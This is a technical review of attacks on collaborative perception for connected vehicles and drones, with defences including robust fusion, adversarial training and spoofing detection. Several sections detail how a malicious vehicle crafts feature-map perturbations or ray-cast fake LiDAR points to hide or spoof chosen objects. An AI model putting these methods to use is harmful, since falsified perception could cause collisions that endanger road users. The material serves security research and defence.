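# Adversarial attacks on multi-agent collaborative perception: malicious agents and how they are detected

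## How agents share what they sense, and what a malicious member can do

In collaborative perception, several machines, called agents, exchange sensor data so that each detects objects better than it could alone. Agents may be cars, drones or roadside sensor units, though most of the research concerns cars with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and turns the reflections into a cloud of 3D points. A single car has blind spots because laser pulses do not pass through obstacles such as a parked truck, and the points thin out with distance. Data from a second viewpoint can fill these blind spots, which better software alone cannot do.

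Whoever controls the second viewpoint can also change what the first car detects. A malicious agent, a group member with valid credentials that sends falsified data, can make the others detect objects that do not exist (spoofing), miss real objects (removal), or put real objects in the wrong place. Engineers can train the shared model in advance to tolerate bad messages. They can also inspect messages during operation and exclude the agent that sends bad ones, which is called reactive detection.

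### From a hidden pedestrian to a list of boxes

*Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* (2026), a research summary from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a simulation of the standard example. Large delivery trucks hide a pedestrian from an automated car that is about to turn left. A roadside LiDAR unit with a clear view broadcasts the pedestrian's position, and the car yields even though its own sensors cannot detect the pedestrian. In the specific scenarios the team tested, collisions with pedestrians fell by up to 98 percent.

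A second car can take the place of the roadside unit and share more than a position. The ego agent is the car that receives the messages, fuses them with its own data and acts on the result. The shared data pass through five steps on their way to the ego agent.

The second car first records the scene. In *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), a simulated dataset for research on vehicle-to-vehicle perception, each car's LiDAR produces 1.3 million points per second over a range of 120 metres, or about 130,000 points in each tenth of a second. A neural network then encodes the points into a feature map, a grid of numbers laid out as a view from above. In DiscoNet, a widely used model, the grid has 32 by 32 cells with 256 numbers in each. The network learned during training which patterns of numbers are useful for finding objects. No single number stands for "pedestrian", and a person cannot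 interpret the patterns by looking at the grid.

The car transmits the grid together with its own position and heading. Because the grid describes the space around the sender, it has to be aligned with the ego agent's coordinates. In the vehicle model that Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, the system warps every incoming grid into the ego agent's frame after transmission. Xu and colleagues do the alignment earlier, by having each neighbour project its LiDAR points into the ego agent's frame before encoding them. With either method, an error in the reported position shifts the pedestrian's apparent position even without an attacker, so a detector of malicious agents has to tolerate such errors from honest agents.

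The ego agent then fuses the aligned maps cell by cell, for instance by taking the average, taking the largest value, or using a learned weighting called attention. The choice affects how much one sender can influence the result. Averaging five maps gives each sender a weight of one fifth, whereas under a maximum, one very large number sets the value of its cell regardless of the other maps. Finally, a second network decodes the fused map into boxes, each with a position, size, object class and confidence score, and a clean-up step removes duplicates.

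Let $X_i$ be the sensor data of agent $i$, $E$ the encoder, $G$ the fusion step (with alignment inside it) and $D$ the decoder. Then

$$F_i = E(X_i), \qquad Y = D\big(G(F_{\text{ego}}, F_1, \dots, F_N)\big),$$

where $F_i$ is the message of agent $i$, $N$ is the number of senders and $Y$ is the ego agent's list of boxes. If agent $m$ is malicious, it adds a perturbation $\delta$ to its message, and the ego agent computes

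$$Y' = D\big(G(F_{\text{ego}}, F_1, \dots, F_m + \delta, \dots, F_N)\big).$$

The ego agent receives only the sum $F_m + \delta$, so every detector needs a substitute for the honest $F_m$ to compare it with.

### What the members send

The same formula covers systems that share data at other stages. In early fusion, the agents send raw sensor data, so $E$ does almost nothing and the ego agent runs the whole detector on the pooled points. In late fusion, each agent runs the whole detector and sends its boxes, and the ego agent only merges them. Sharing feature maps, as in the example above, is intermediate fusion.

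Xu and colleagues compared all of these on their dataset with four LiDAR detectors. The table gives their results for one detector, PointPillar, as average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 explained later. The data rates are rough calculations that assume ten frames per second and four bytes per number. They are for the LiDAR stream just described with four numbers per point, the DiscoNet grid without compression, and thirty boxes of eight numbers each.

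| | Data per sender | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 | What a malicious sender can falsify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | none | 0.679 | 0.602 | nothing |
| Late fusion | about 0.01 MB/s | 0.858 | 0.781 | boxes and their confidence scores |
| Early fusion | about 21 MB/s | 0.891 | 0.800 | individual LiDAR points |
| Intermediate fusion | about 10 MB/s | 0.908 | 0.815 | any number in the feature map |

Most of the gain comes from sharing any data at all. Late fusion closes more than three quarters of the gap between a lone car and the best system, using around a thousandth of the bandwidth. Intermediate fusion beat early fusion in nearly every comparison, except with the PIXOR detector on a digital copy of Culver City in Los Angeles. The team that ran the comparisons also developed the winning fusion method, so its narrow margin over early fusion deserves less weight than the wide margin over no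 sharing.

Feature maps don't always save as much bandwidth as the table suggests. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting malicious agents, uses a second model whose feature maps come in three resolutions and hold about 2.8 million numbers per frame. Sending them uncompressed would take about 113 MB per second, over five times the raw LiDAR stream. Intermediate fusion saves bandwidth only when the sender compresses the map or transmits part of it. Xu and colleagues include a compression step for this reason and report that accuracy holds up well even at high compression.

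Falsifying a box takes no skill. Falsifying a point cloud takes some knowledge of physics, because the points must lie along the angles at which the laser fires, have a plausible density and leave a shadow behind any solid object. A false feature map is hard to recognise because feature maps follow no such obvious rules, but the attacker must find numbers that still have the intended effect after fusion with maps from honest agents. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, consider intermediate fusion, in which agents share feature maps, the hardest case for an attacker and the most realistic one, since early fusion needs too much bandwidth. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, also leave out early fusion, adding that few existing defences support it. Most of the evidence on detectors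 therefore concerns intermediate fusion.

### Adversarial perturbations

A change to a neural network's input that is too small for a person to notice can completely change its output. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. In collaborative perception, the attacker perturbs the feature map in its message, usually changing each number by at most a chosen amount $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a value of 0.73 can become anything from 0.63 to 0.83. Changing one number this much has little effect, but a DiscoNet map has 262,144 numbers, and the attacker can shift each one in the direction that does the most damage to the output.

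Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to find those directions. The attacker writes down a quantity $L$ that measures success, for example how far the confidence in real objects has dropped. Calculus on the network's weights shows, for each number in the message, whether raising or lowering it would increase $L$. The attacker moves every number a small step $\alpha$ the right way, cuts back any total change that exceeds the limit, and repeats:

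$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

This cutting back is called the "projection". Zhao and colleagues ran 10 steps of size $\epsilon/5$ on one dataset and 80 steps of size $\epsilon/30$ on another, both enough for a number to move from one end of its permitted range to the other. They set $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2 on the first dataset and between 1.0 and 2.0 on the second. These values are in feature-map units, which differ between models, so a larger $\epsilon$ in one paper does not mean a cruder attack than a smaller $\epsilon$ in another.

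A malicious car can transmit any numbers, so it doesn't have to keep its changes within $\epsilon$. Tu and colleagues, who introduced attacks on shared feature maps, keep the limit because they consider messages that look honest the most dangerous, since these are hard to detect. But the limit is only a rough proxy for stealth, because a test of the whole map can detect a change that is small in every number.

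### How researchers score attacks and detectors

Object detection researchers score a predicted box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, seen from above, and the predicted box sits 1 metre too far forward, the boxes share 6 square metres and cover 10, for an IoU of 0.6. If the predicted box sits 1 metre too far to the side, they share 4 square metres and cover 12, for an IoU of 0.33. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as correct and the second as an error, although both are off by the same distance.

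Average precision (AP) summarises the accuracy of many boxes in one number. Suppose a scene has four cars and the detector outputs five boxes. In order of falling confidence, they are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. At each correct box, we calculate the share of boxes so far that were correct, which gives 1, 1 and 0.75. Adding these and dividing by the four real cars gives an AP of 0.69. Benchmarks use slightly different versions of this formula. AP@0.5 and AP@0.7 use IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 to decide whether a box is correct. If an attacker spoofs one extra car and the detector gives it the highest confidence, the AP in this example falls to 0.44.

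Benchmarks calculate average precision (AP) over boxes pooled from thousands of frames, so an attack that erases one car at one intersection barely changes the score, even if the result on the road is dangerous. AP suits attacks that try to ruin all detections at once. Papers on targeted attacks instead report how often the chosen object appeared or vanished.

Detectors of malicious agents are measured by their true positive rate and false positive rate. If a detector flags 90 of 100 malicious senders, its true positive rate is 90 percent. If it also flags 30 of 1,000 honest senders, its false positive rate is 3 percent. Three quarters of the flags in that sample are correct, but with one malicious sender for every thousand honest ones, nearly all of the same detector's flags would be wrong. Many papers also report the AP after excluding flagged agents, alongside the AP of an oracle defender,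 a hypothetical defender that knows which agents are malicious. The oracle's AP is the practical ceiling, and it can be lower than the AP without an attack because excluding a malicious agent also loses the view it could have provided.

### The attacker

Attackers in this literature usually control a member of the group. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, assume the attacker physically controls at least one participating vehicle, including its sensors, software and transmissions, but cannot break the cryptography or take over the honest vehicles. They also rule out an attacker who controls every vehicle around a victim on a busy road, because this would be too costly. That is reasonable for a busy road, but on a quiet one with two connected cars, a single malicious car is half the group, and a defence that relies on honest agents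 outvoting it cannot work.

Most experiments assume that the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network's weights. This can be realistic, because members of an intermediate-fusion group often run the same network, so the attacker can take the weights from its own car. When the cars run different networks, the attacker has to prepare the perturbation on a substitute model. Tu and colleagues found that perturbations prepared on an ordinary substitute almost never transfer, because two networks trained for the same job can store the same information in different parts of the feature map. The attack worked much better after they trained the substitute to imitate the victim's messages, which a member of the group receives anyway. White-box results are probably a fair guide to how well attacks work on a fleet with one shared model, but they probably overestimate how well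 attacks work on a mixed fleet.

Time is the tighter constraint. Collaborative perception runs at 10 to 20 frames per second, as Zhang, Zhang and Mao note, which leaves the attacker 50 to 100 milliseconds to compute and send a false message. The attacker also does not yet have the other agents' data for the same frame, because they are still recording and transmitting it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues criticise the attack by Tu and colleagues because it uses every agent's current data to compute the perturbation. Their own attacks prepare the perturbation on the previous frame and then adjust it to fit the next one. An experiment that gives the attacker the current frame is closer to the worst case than to what a car on the road could do.

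The last assumption is that the ego agent is honest. Zhao and colleagues make this assumption, and most detectors depend on it, because the ego agent's own sensor data are then the only data the defence can trust. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops the assumption and proposes a defence for a group in which no vehicle is trusted. Even an honest ego agent is a limited reference, however. It joined the group to learn about places its sensors do not reach, so it has no data of its own to contradict a false message about them. If a malicious car reports an empty crossing behind the delivery truck, the ego agent has no LiDAR returns from there to confirm or refute the report.

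### Why signed messages do not solve the problem

Connected vehicles already protect their messages. In *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe*, a presentation on the connected-vehicle services that European road operators run, Böhm (2025) describes messages with a security header "for authenticity and trust". Böhm also quotes the EU's legal definition of such systems, under which users exchange trusted messages with no prior knowledge of each other. A car can accept a warning from an unknown sender because a recognised authority has issued the sender's certificate.

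A digital signature shows that the holder of a certificate sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading it. Neither shows whether the content is true. Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out that the attacker changes the data before the car's software wraps it in a protocol message, which is when the protection starts, so the false feature map gets a valid signature. They also object that trusted execution environments, hardware that shields a program from the rest of the computer, are difficult to deploy and open to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Even if this hardware worked perfectly, it would process whatever data came from the sensors, which the attacker controls.

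Signatures still matter after detection, because without them a malicious agent could return under a new name as soon as the group excluded it, and an authority would have no certificate to revoke.

### The datasets

Four datasets recur in the experiments. V2X-Sim is simulated, and the malicious-agent experiments by Zhao and colleagues that use it have only a few agents per scene. OPV2V, also simulated, has 11,464 frames from 73 scenes, each with two to seven connected cars and about three on average. DAIR-V2X was recorded on real roads and pairs one vehicle with one roadside unit. V2X-Real was also recorded in the real world, and Liu and colleagues (2026) and Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) both use it alongside OPV2V.

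Group size limits what these datasets can test. With only two agents, as in DAIR-V2X, no majority can settle a disagreement, and with three, a single malicious agent is a third of the group. Even when the driving is real, the attacks are digital, because researchers alter one agent's message after the recording is made. OPV2V also labels only vehicles, so its scores don't measure whether agents detect hidden pedestrians, which is the usual argument for the technology. There is even less evidence on drones. The "drone" experiment by Tu and colleagues used synthetic images of objects on a table, taken from two to seven viewpoints.

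### What vehicles share today

Cars on public roads exchange much less than these systems assume. Böhm counts 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units in Europe. According to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* (2025), Volkswagen alone has built more than two million of its cars for Europe with the technology, and they mainly exchange location data and warnings, such as of a traffic jam ahead, an approaching ambulance or roadworks. Common EU specifications are still not law. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), Parliament and the Council blocked a first attempt in 2019, and work on a new one is at the stage of workshops and a supporting study.

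China has more infrastructure but few cars that can use it. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026), a market analysis, reports that the country has over 11,000 roadside units but that around 4 percent of vehicles had the technology in 2025. In the United States, USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026), a September newsletter, describes three federally funded sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Two had held readiness demonstrations by then, with services such as red-light warnings and signal priority for emergency vehicles.

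Sharing of sensor data itself has reached the demonstration stage. FHWA showed its pedestrian scenario with real vehicles in Atlanta in August 2025, using a roadside camera and SAE J3224, a standard message format for detected objects. In March 2026 the car-parts supplier Aptiv presented a proof of concept in which one vehicle passes perception data to another over a 5G network. The Atlanta demonstration was late fusion, because it sent finished detections. Zhang, Zhang and Mao leave out late fusion because attacking it is trivial, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues do the same. Two of the main attack studies therefore do not test the form of sharing closest to use on public roads. Their experiments on feature maps concern systems that none of these deployment programmes reports running.

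## Small changes to shared feature maps that degrade all detections

Research on attacks against shared feature maps began in 2021, when Tu and colleagues showed that one agent could degrade all of the ego agent's detections with a barely visible change to the feature map it sends. The attack removes boxes from real cars, puts boxes on empty road and shifts the boxes that remain. It does not target a particular object, as some later attacks do.

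The main experiments used V2VNet, a vehicle model that fuses maps with a graph neural network (GNN), which averages the incoming maps as part of a longer learned computation. The data began as LiDAR logs of real drives, from which a simulator reconstructed what other vehicles in each scene would have recorded, giving up to seven agents per frame. One vehicle in each log played the attacker throughout. Scores are AP@0.7, on a scale from 0 to 100.

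### What the attacker optimises

The decoder produces many candidate boxes, most of them on background, before the clean-up step removes duplicates. The attacker records the model's output for honest messages, then pushes the new output as far from the recorded one as possible. The attacker doesn't need to know where the real cars are, because the recorded output is a good enough substitute.

For candidate $m$, let $b_m$ be the box in the honest output and $b'_m$ the box under attack. If the honest output classed the candidate as an object, $p'_m$ is the confidence in that class under attack. If the honest output classed it as background, $q'_m$ is the confidence under attack in the likeliest object class. The attacker looks for the perturbation that minimises the sum of

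$$\ell_m = \begin{cases} -\log(1-p'_m)\cdot \mathrm{IoU}(b'_m, b_m) & \text{if } m \text{ was an object,}\\[2pt] \lambda\,(q'_m)^{\gamma}\,\log(1-q'_m) & \text{if } m \text{ was background,}\end{cases}$$

while changing no number in the message by more than $\epsilon$.

The first line is large when the model still detects a real object confidently and in the right place. For a car detected with confidence 0.9, it is 2.3. Lowering the confidence to 0.5 reduces it to 0.69, and then shifting the box until its IoU with the old one is 0.5 reduces it to 0.35. The second line falls as the confidence in a nonexistent object rises. The published formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which is presumably a misprint because it would make the attack suppress false objects, contradicting the accompanying text. Tu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $\gamma$ to 1, and ignored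 candidates on which the honest output was unsure.

A simpler attack would reverse the model's training loss. The logarithm in the formula works better because it produces larger gradients for confident candidates. For a real object, the gradient with respect to confidence has a magnitude of 10 at confidence 0.9 and 2 at 0.5, whereas the reversed training loss gives 1.1 and 2. The clean-up step keeps the most confident box in each spot, so the attacker has to lower the confidence of those boxes. With two agents, the reversed training loss reduced AP to 20.8, and the new formula reduced it to 7.55.

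Some later papers use a different formula. Zhao and colleagues keep only the first line, so their attack hides objects without deliberately creating any. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a detector of malicious agents, maximises the ordinary detection loss. All of them describe the attack as PGD, a term that refers to the search procedure and doesn't specify the attack's goal.

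The vehicle attack takes only one gradient step per frame. One step would normally be too few, but consecutive LiDAR frames are so similar that the attacker can start from the previous frame's perturbation and improve it. With two agents, AP was 7.55 when the attacker reused the previous perturbation and 56.98 when it started from scratch in every frame. Tu and colleagues also shifted the perturbation to match the car's own motion, which they call a modest improvement. This made almost no difference with two or four agents and lowered AP by about one point with six.

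Random noise of the same size had no effect on detection, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes. The attack is also hard to aim at a specific object. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues repeated it on their own scenes, AP fell by about 62 percent, but the car they wanted to add appeared in only 21.7 percent of cases and the car they wanted to remove disappeared in 14.0 percent.

### Why honest agents weaken the attack

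Suppose the ego agent fuses $N$ maps, its own included, by averaging them. If agent $m$ adds $\delta$ to its map, the fused map becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i + \delta\Big) = \bar F + \frac{\delta}{N},$$

where $\bar F$ is the honest average. The attacker's change arrives with a weight of $1/N$.

For example, the ego agent's value for one number in the map might be 0.70 and the attacker's honest value 0.73, but the attacker sends 0.83, the most that $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows. With only these two agents, the attack raises the average from 0.715 to 0.765, a shift of 0.05. If two more honest agents contribute 0.74 and 0.72, the attack raises the average from 0.7225 to 0.7475, a shift of 0.025. With six agents, the shift would be about 0.017.

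The measured AP follows the same pattern. When one agent was malicious, V2VNet's AP fell from 82.19 to 7.55 with two agents in total, from 89.93 to 52.31 with four, and from 92.94 to 76.18 with six. The loss halves from about 75 points with two agents to 38 with four, as the formula would suggest, then shrinks faster than the formula to 17 points with six. Six agents with one attacker still have a lower AP than two honest agents.

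The weight of $1/N$ only partly explains the GNN's robustness. When Tu and colleagues replaced the whole GNN with a plain average, accuracy without an attack was nearly the same, but AP under attack was far lower than with the GNN: 0.90 with two agents, 12.93 with four and 41.77 with six. The layers around the average evidently matter as much as the average itself.

Dilution also depends on the attacker keeping its changes within $\epsilon$. In a group of six, an attacker can produce the same 0.05 shift as in a group of two by changing its numbers by 0.3 instead of 0.1. More honest agents therefore force the attacker to either accept a weaker attack or make a larger change, which is easier to detect.

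### Two and three attackers

Adding attackers counteracts the dilution. Tu and colleagues compared independent attackers, who each assume that all other messages are honest, with colluding attackers, who jointly optimise their perturbations. In a group of four, two independent attackers reduced AP to 39.02 and two colluding ones reduced it to 28.31. When all three senders in the group were malicious, AP fell to 24.27 without collusion and 12.07 with it. In a group of six, two colluding attackers reduced AP to 54.50, about the same as a single attacker did in a group of four.

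Collusion helps because an independent attacker prepares its change without accounting for the other attackers' changes to the fused map. The advantage here was 10 to 16 points, but it can be smaller. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues with a different model, four agents and no defence, collusion lowered AP by less than 1.5 points, from 21.55 to 20.20 with two attackers and from 15.76 to 14.35 with three. Independent attackers had already done so much damage that little was left to gain. Zhao and colleagues were more interested in whether collusion helps attackers evade the detector proposed in their paper.

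When half the agents were malicious, the attack did less damage in larger groups. One malicious agent out of two left an AP of 7.55, two colluding agents out of four left 28.31, and three out of six left 35.13. A larger group has more honest viewpoints on the same scene. The experiments that follow mostly have between two and six agents, so actual results may be better at a crowded junction and worse on a country road.

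### The image experiment

Tu and colleagues also ran the attack on their synthetic tabletop images, which stand in for the views of a drone fleet. Each scene has four to eight objects from ten classes, seen in small colour images with depth information from points on a half-sphere above the table. The model converts each image into 3D features, then aligns and averages them. The attacker had 15 gradient steps per scene instead of one.

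The attack was even more effective than on LiDAR. With two agents, it reduced AP from about 66 to 0.37. AP under attack was 4.45 with four agents and 13.77 with six. Plain averaging probably accounts for part of the difference, since V2VNet was also much weaker with a plain average.

The experiment shows that the problem is not specific to LiDAR. It is much weaker evidence about drones, because its cameras are stationary and pointed at a table, and their exact positions are known. A real drone moves and vibrates, and its position estimate is slightly wrong. The results don't show whether such errors would weaken the attack or make it harder to distinguish from ordinary noise.

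### Attacks built on a substitute model

All the figures so far assume that the attacker has the victim's network. With two agents, a perturbation prepared on an ordinary substitute network reduced V2VNet's AP only from 82.19 to 81.31, even though the substitute had the same architecture and training data as the victim.

The obstacle is that the two feature maps are arranged differently. Two networks could be identical except that channels 5 and 12 are swapped throughout. They would detect the same objects, but a perturbation that lowers channel 12 in one would have to lower channel 5 in the other, because lowering channel 12 there would change something unrelated. In practice the differences are larger than a swap, and training from a new random starting point is enough to cause them.

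To align the substitute's feature maps with the victim's, Tu and colleagues added a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real messages from the substitute's. The substitute's encoder learns simultaneously to detect objects and to produce maps that the discriminator classifies as real. The attacker doesn't need the sensor data behind the real messages.

Alignment reduced AP to 72.45 on LiDAR, and adding another technique for improving transfer reduced it to 71.76. On images, AP started at 66.28 and fell to 42.59 with alignment and 35.69 with both techniques. An attacker with the real weights reduces AP to 7.55 on LiDAR and below 1 on images, so the two techniques together do about a seventh as much damage on LiDAR and just under half as much on images.

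*From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a fleet of cars from different manufacturers may be less safe than these results imply. It studies systems for mixed fleets, in which agents with different sensors and encoders translate their feature maps into a form the ego agent can use. Its attack, HetPoison, uses a network trained in advance to produce perturbations. On the road, the network needs only one pass of about 2 milliseconds, with no gradient calculation.

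Two of these systems, HEAL and STAMP, convert maps into shared spaces of ordinary continuous numbers. A generator trained on STAMP reduced STAMP's AP@0.5 from 89.9 to 6.3, and one trained on HEAL reduced it to 7.2. On V2X-Real, the recorded dataset, the two generators reduced it from 72.0 to 34.0 and 35.4, respectively. Cars in a mixed fleet need compatible feature maps to use each other's data, and this compatibility seems to give the attacker the alignment that Tu and colleagues had to train for. The perturbations also removed the detections of 39 to 51 percent of the objects visible only to the ego agent's own LiDAR.

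HetPoison can change each feature value by as much as the ego agent's own value at that position, or by the map's average value if that is larger. These changes are large enough that random noise of the same size lowered HEAL's score from 86.6 to 74.4. The attack also transfers well only between systems with compatible feature spaces. When Wang and colleagues ran the same test between three ordinary LiDAR models with no translation step, AP stayed above 80 in five of the six pairings, which agrees with the 2021 result.

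### Fusion rules that limit one sender

Engineers can make the model less sensitive to any single message without knowing anything about the attack. The best-known way is to replace the average with the median, the middle value after sorting. If four honest agents report 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.75 and an attacker reports 50, the average is about 10.6 and the median is 0.74. The median would still be 0.74 if the attacker reported 5,000.

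Tu and colleagues tried this inside V2VNet, along with a "soft" median that reduces the influence of outliers instead of discarding them. The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.7 with one attacker.

| Fusion | No attack: 2 / 4 / 6 agents | Attack: 2 / 4 / 6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.09 / 89.25 / 92.43 | 0.90 / 12.93 / 41.77 |
| GNN with average | 82.19 / 89.93 / 92.94 | 7.55 / 52.31 / 76.18 |
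| GNN with median | 82.11 / 87.12 / 90.75 | 12.8 / 67.70 / 86.30 |
| GNN with soft median | 82.19 / 89.67 / 92.49 | 21.53 / 61.37 / 84.99 |

With six agents, the median recovers about 10 of the 17 AP points lost to the attack, but it lowers AP by about 2 points when nobody attacks. The soft median recovers nearly as much and lowers AP by less than half a point when nobody attacks. With two agents, neither helps much because there is no majority to define a normal value.

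Taking the median of the agents' feature maps can remove objects that only one agent sees. If only one car out of five can see a pedestrian behind a truck, its honest values are outliers in the feature-map cells where the pedestrian is, and the median discards them. This lowers average precision (AP) only slightly because most objects are visible to several agents.

Maximum fusion withstands small changes better than its weakness to a single huge number would suggest. An attacker who stays within $\epsilon$ can raise the maximum only slightly and cannot push it below what the honest agents report. *All Vehicles Can Lie* compared fusion methods under a PGD attack with two of five vehicles malicious. Maximum fusion kept an AP@0.5 of 27.16, against 16.51 for averaging and 20.97 for DiscoNet, which learns its weights. A car on its own reached 56.35, so all three methods were worse under attack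 than no collaboration. Learned attention is also vulnerable, as Zhang, Zhang and Mao succeeded in 93.3 percent of attacks on a model with attention-based fusion, using a different, targeted method.

Restricting what agents may send has a stronger effect. In CodeFilling, another system that Wang and colleagues attacked, agents send the index of the closest entry in a shared codebook instead of the feature values themselves, so most small changes round back to the same entry. Perturbations from generators trained on other systems left AP@0.5 at about 85 or 86, against 87.6 without an attack, and a generator trained on CodeFilling itself reduced it only to 70.9. However, the attack removed 96.5 percent of the objects that only the other agents could see. The overall score barely reflects this loss because those objects are a small part of the test set.

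### Adversarial training

Adversarial training hardens the model by attacking it while it learns. For each training scene, the developer computes the most damaging perturbation within $\epsilon$, adds it to one agent's message, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that it detects the objects anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{scenes}}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L_{\text{det}}\big(D(G(F_{\text{ego}},\dots,F_m+\delta,\dots,F_N)),\,Y_{\text{true}}\big)\Big].$$

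Here $L_{\text{det}}$ measures detection errors against the true boxes $Y_{\text{true}}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training scenes. Training is slower because every scene needs its own attack, but there is no added computation once the car is on the road.

In tests by Tu and colleagues, adversarial training removed the problem almost entirely. V2VNet's AP under attack with two agents rose from 7.55 to 83.44, and on images it rose from below 1 to 66.00. Accuracy without an attack also rose slightly, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it in single-agent models.

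The score of 83.44 under attack is suspicious because the same model scored 82.60 without an attack. The attack improved detection, so it failed to find a harmful direction, and one gradient step per frame may be too few against a hardened model. The image result is better evidence because the attacker had 15 steps and the hardened model still lost only about one point.

The next experiment varied the number of colluding attackers in a group of four. The columns give the number of attackers in the test.

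| Training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 attacker | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 attackers | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 attackers | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

A model trained against one attacker dropped to 75.28 against three, which is well short of full protection but 63 points better than with no adversarial training. A model trained against three attackers lost less than half a point of ordinary accuracy and performed well in every column of the results, so on these figures a developer would have little reason to train against fewer.

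The model can score 88.51 even when every sender is malicious, probably because the perturbation is limited to $\epsilon = 0.1$. The information in the honest feature map is still present after a change that small, and the model has learned to use it. An attacker who ignores the limit and sends a completely different map leaves no honest information to use. These tests use the same $\epsilon$ for training and attack, so they don't show how large a perturbation the model can withstand.

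### Why later papers call it ineffective

Later papers describe adversarial training less favourably. Zhao and colleagues write that it cannot effectively mitigate the threat. *All Vehicles Can Lie* says that adversarial training has limited generalisation and requires a lot of computation. The survey *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls it effective but adds that it cannot generalise to unseen attackers.

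No new test supports most of this. Zhao and colleagues compare their detector with one earlier detector and an oracle, not with a hardened model. *All Vehicles Can Lie* also compares detectors with one another in its main experiments.

Li and colleagues trained a model against PGD and then attacked it with two methods, in a V2X-Sim scene with six vehicles, one of them malicious. Against PGD, the hardened model had an AP@0.5 of 75.6, compared with 44.2 for an undefended model and 81.8 for a group with no attacker. Against the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the perturbation differently, it had 43.2. The ego agent alone scored 64.1, so under C&W the car would have detected objects more accurately without the other vehicles' data.

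This is limited evidence that hardening against one attack can fail against another. It comes from one ego agent in a single scene of 100 frames. The C&W attack ran for 30 iterations and the PGD attack for 15, so they differed in number of iterations as well as method. Li and colleagues also don't report how an undefended model performs against C&W, so the training may have helped a little or not at all. C&W may be the stronger attack, since in *All Vehicles Can Lie* it did more damage than PGD to undefended models under all five fusion methods.

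The two sets of results are compatible. The protection mostly held when Tu and colleagues changed the number of attackers but kept the attack method, and it collapsed when Li and colleagues changed the method. The defence raised AP from 12 to 88 against the attack it trained on, so "ineffective" is too strong a word, but a developer can't count on the attacker choosing that attack. Neither team trained a model on several attack methods at once, which is the obvious next experiment.

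Any such test would also need a well-tuned attack. Wang and colleagues found that the standard per-frame attack, which uses one step size for the whole map, left HEAL with an AP@0.5 of 82.2, higher than under random noise. When they scaled the steps to the permitted range of each number in the map, the same attack reduced the score to 37.3. HEAL had no special protection and had looked robust only because the first attack was badly tuned. A hardened model can look robust for the same reason.

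Hardening also leaves the malicious agent in the group, where it can try other perturbations until one works. Zhao and colleagues see detection as having an advantage because it identifies the sender as well as protecting the ego agent.

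## Making a chosen object appear or disappear

When Zhang, Jin and colleagues repeated the attack by Tu and colleagues, it added an average of 56 false boxes per frame and hid about four real objects. Many of the false boxes were off the road or faced the wrong way for their lane. Anyone looking at the result would see these errors, and a simple program would detect them by comparing the boxes with a road map. The ego agent could then ignore the other agents and rely on its own sensors.

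An attacker who wants to cause a collision needs to hide a particular car from the ego agent at a particular moment. The untargeted attack rarely affected a chosen object, succeeding 14 percent of the time for removal and 22 percent for spoofing. A targeted attack is more dangerous because the attacker picks the object that matters to the ego agent's next decision. It is also harder to notice, since one extra car in an ordinary lane looks like normal traffic. The right method depends on what the agents share.

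### Early fusion: simulated laser returns

In early fusion the malicious agent sends a point cloud, so to spoof a car it must fabricate the laser returns a car would produce. It places a 3D model of a car at the chosen spot and uses ray casting to calculate where its own LiDAR beams would hit the model. Each calculated point replaces the beam's real point, which is usually on the road behind the fake car. The fake car therefore leaves a shadow with no points behind it and has fewer points the farther it is from the LiDAR, as a real car would.

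Object detectors are more confident when points are dense and cover more of the surface, but a single viewpoint gives few points, all on one side of the car. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore let the simulated beams pass through the model of the car, record every surface each beam crosses, and pick one crossing per beam at random, favouring those near honest vehicles. The points then cover the far side of the car too. The method raised the success rate of spoofing from 70.3 to 83.7 percent.

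The attack also makes LiDAR beams appear to pass through solid surfaces, where real beams would stop. CARLO, an existing detector of LiDAR spoofing, measures how much of a supposedly solid object the beams passed through. It flagged 77.7 percent of these attacks, with a false positive rate of 3.9 percent. When the attacker let fewer beams through, CARLO's true positive rate fell to 63.8 percent and its false positive rate rose to 14.7 percent, while the attack's success rate fell by only 5.6 percent. With no beams passing through, CARLO did little better than chance, and spoofing still worked in about 70 percent of cases.

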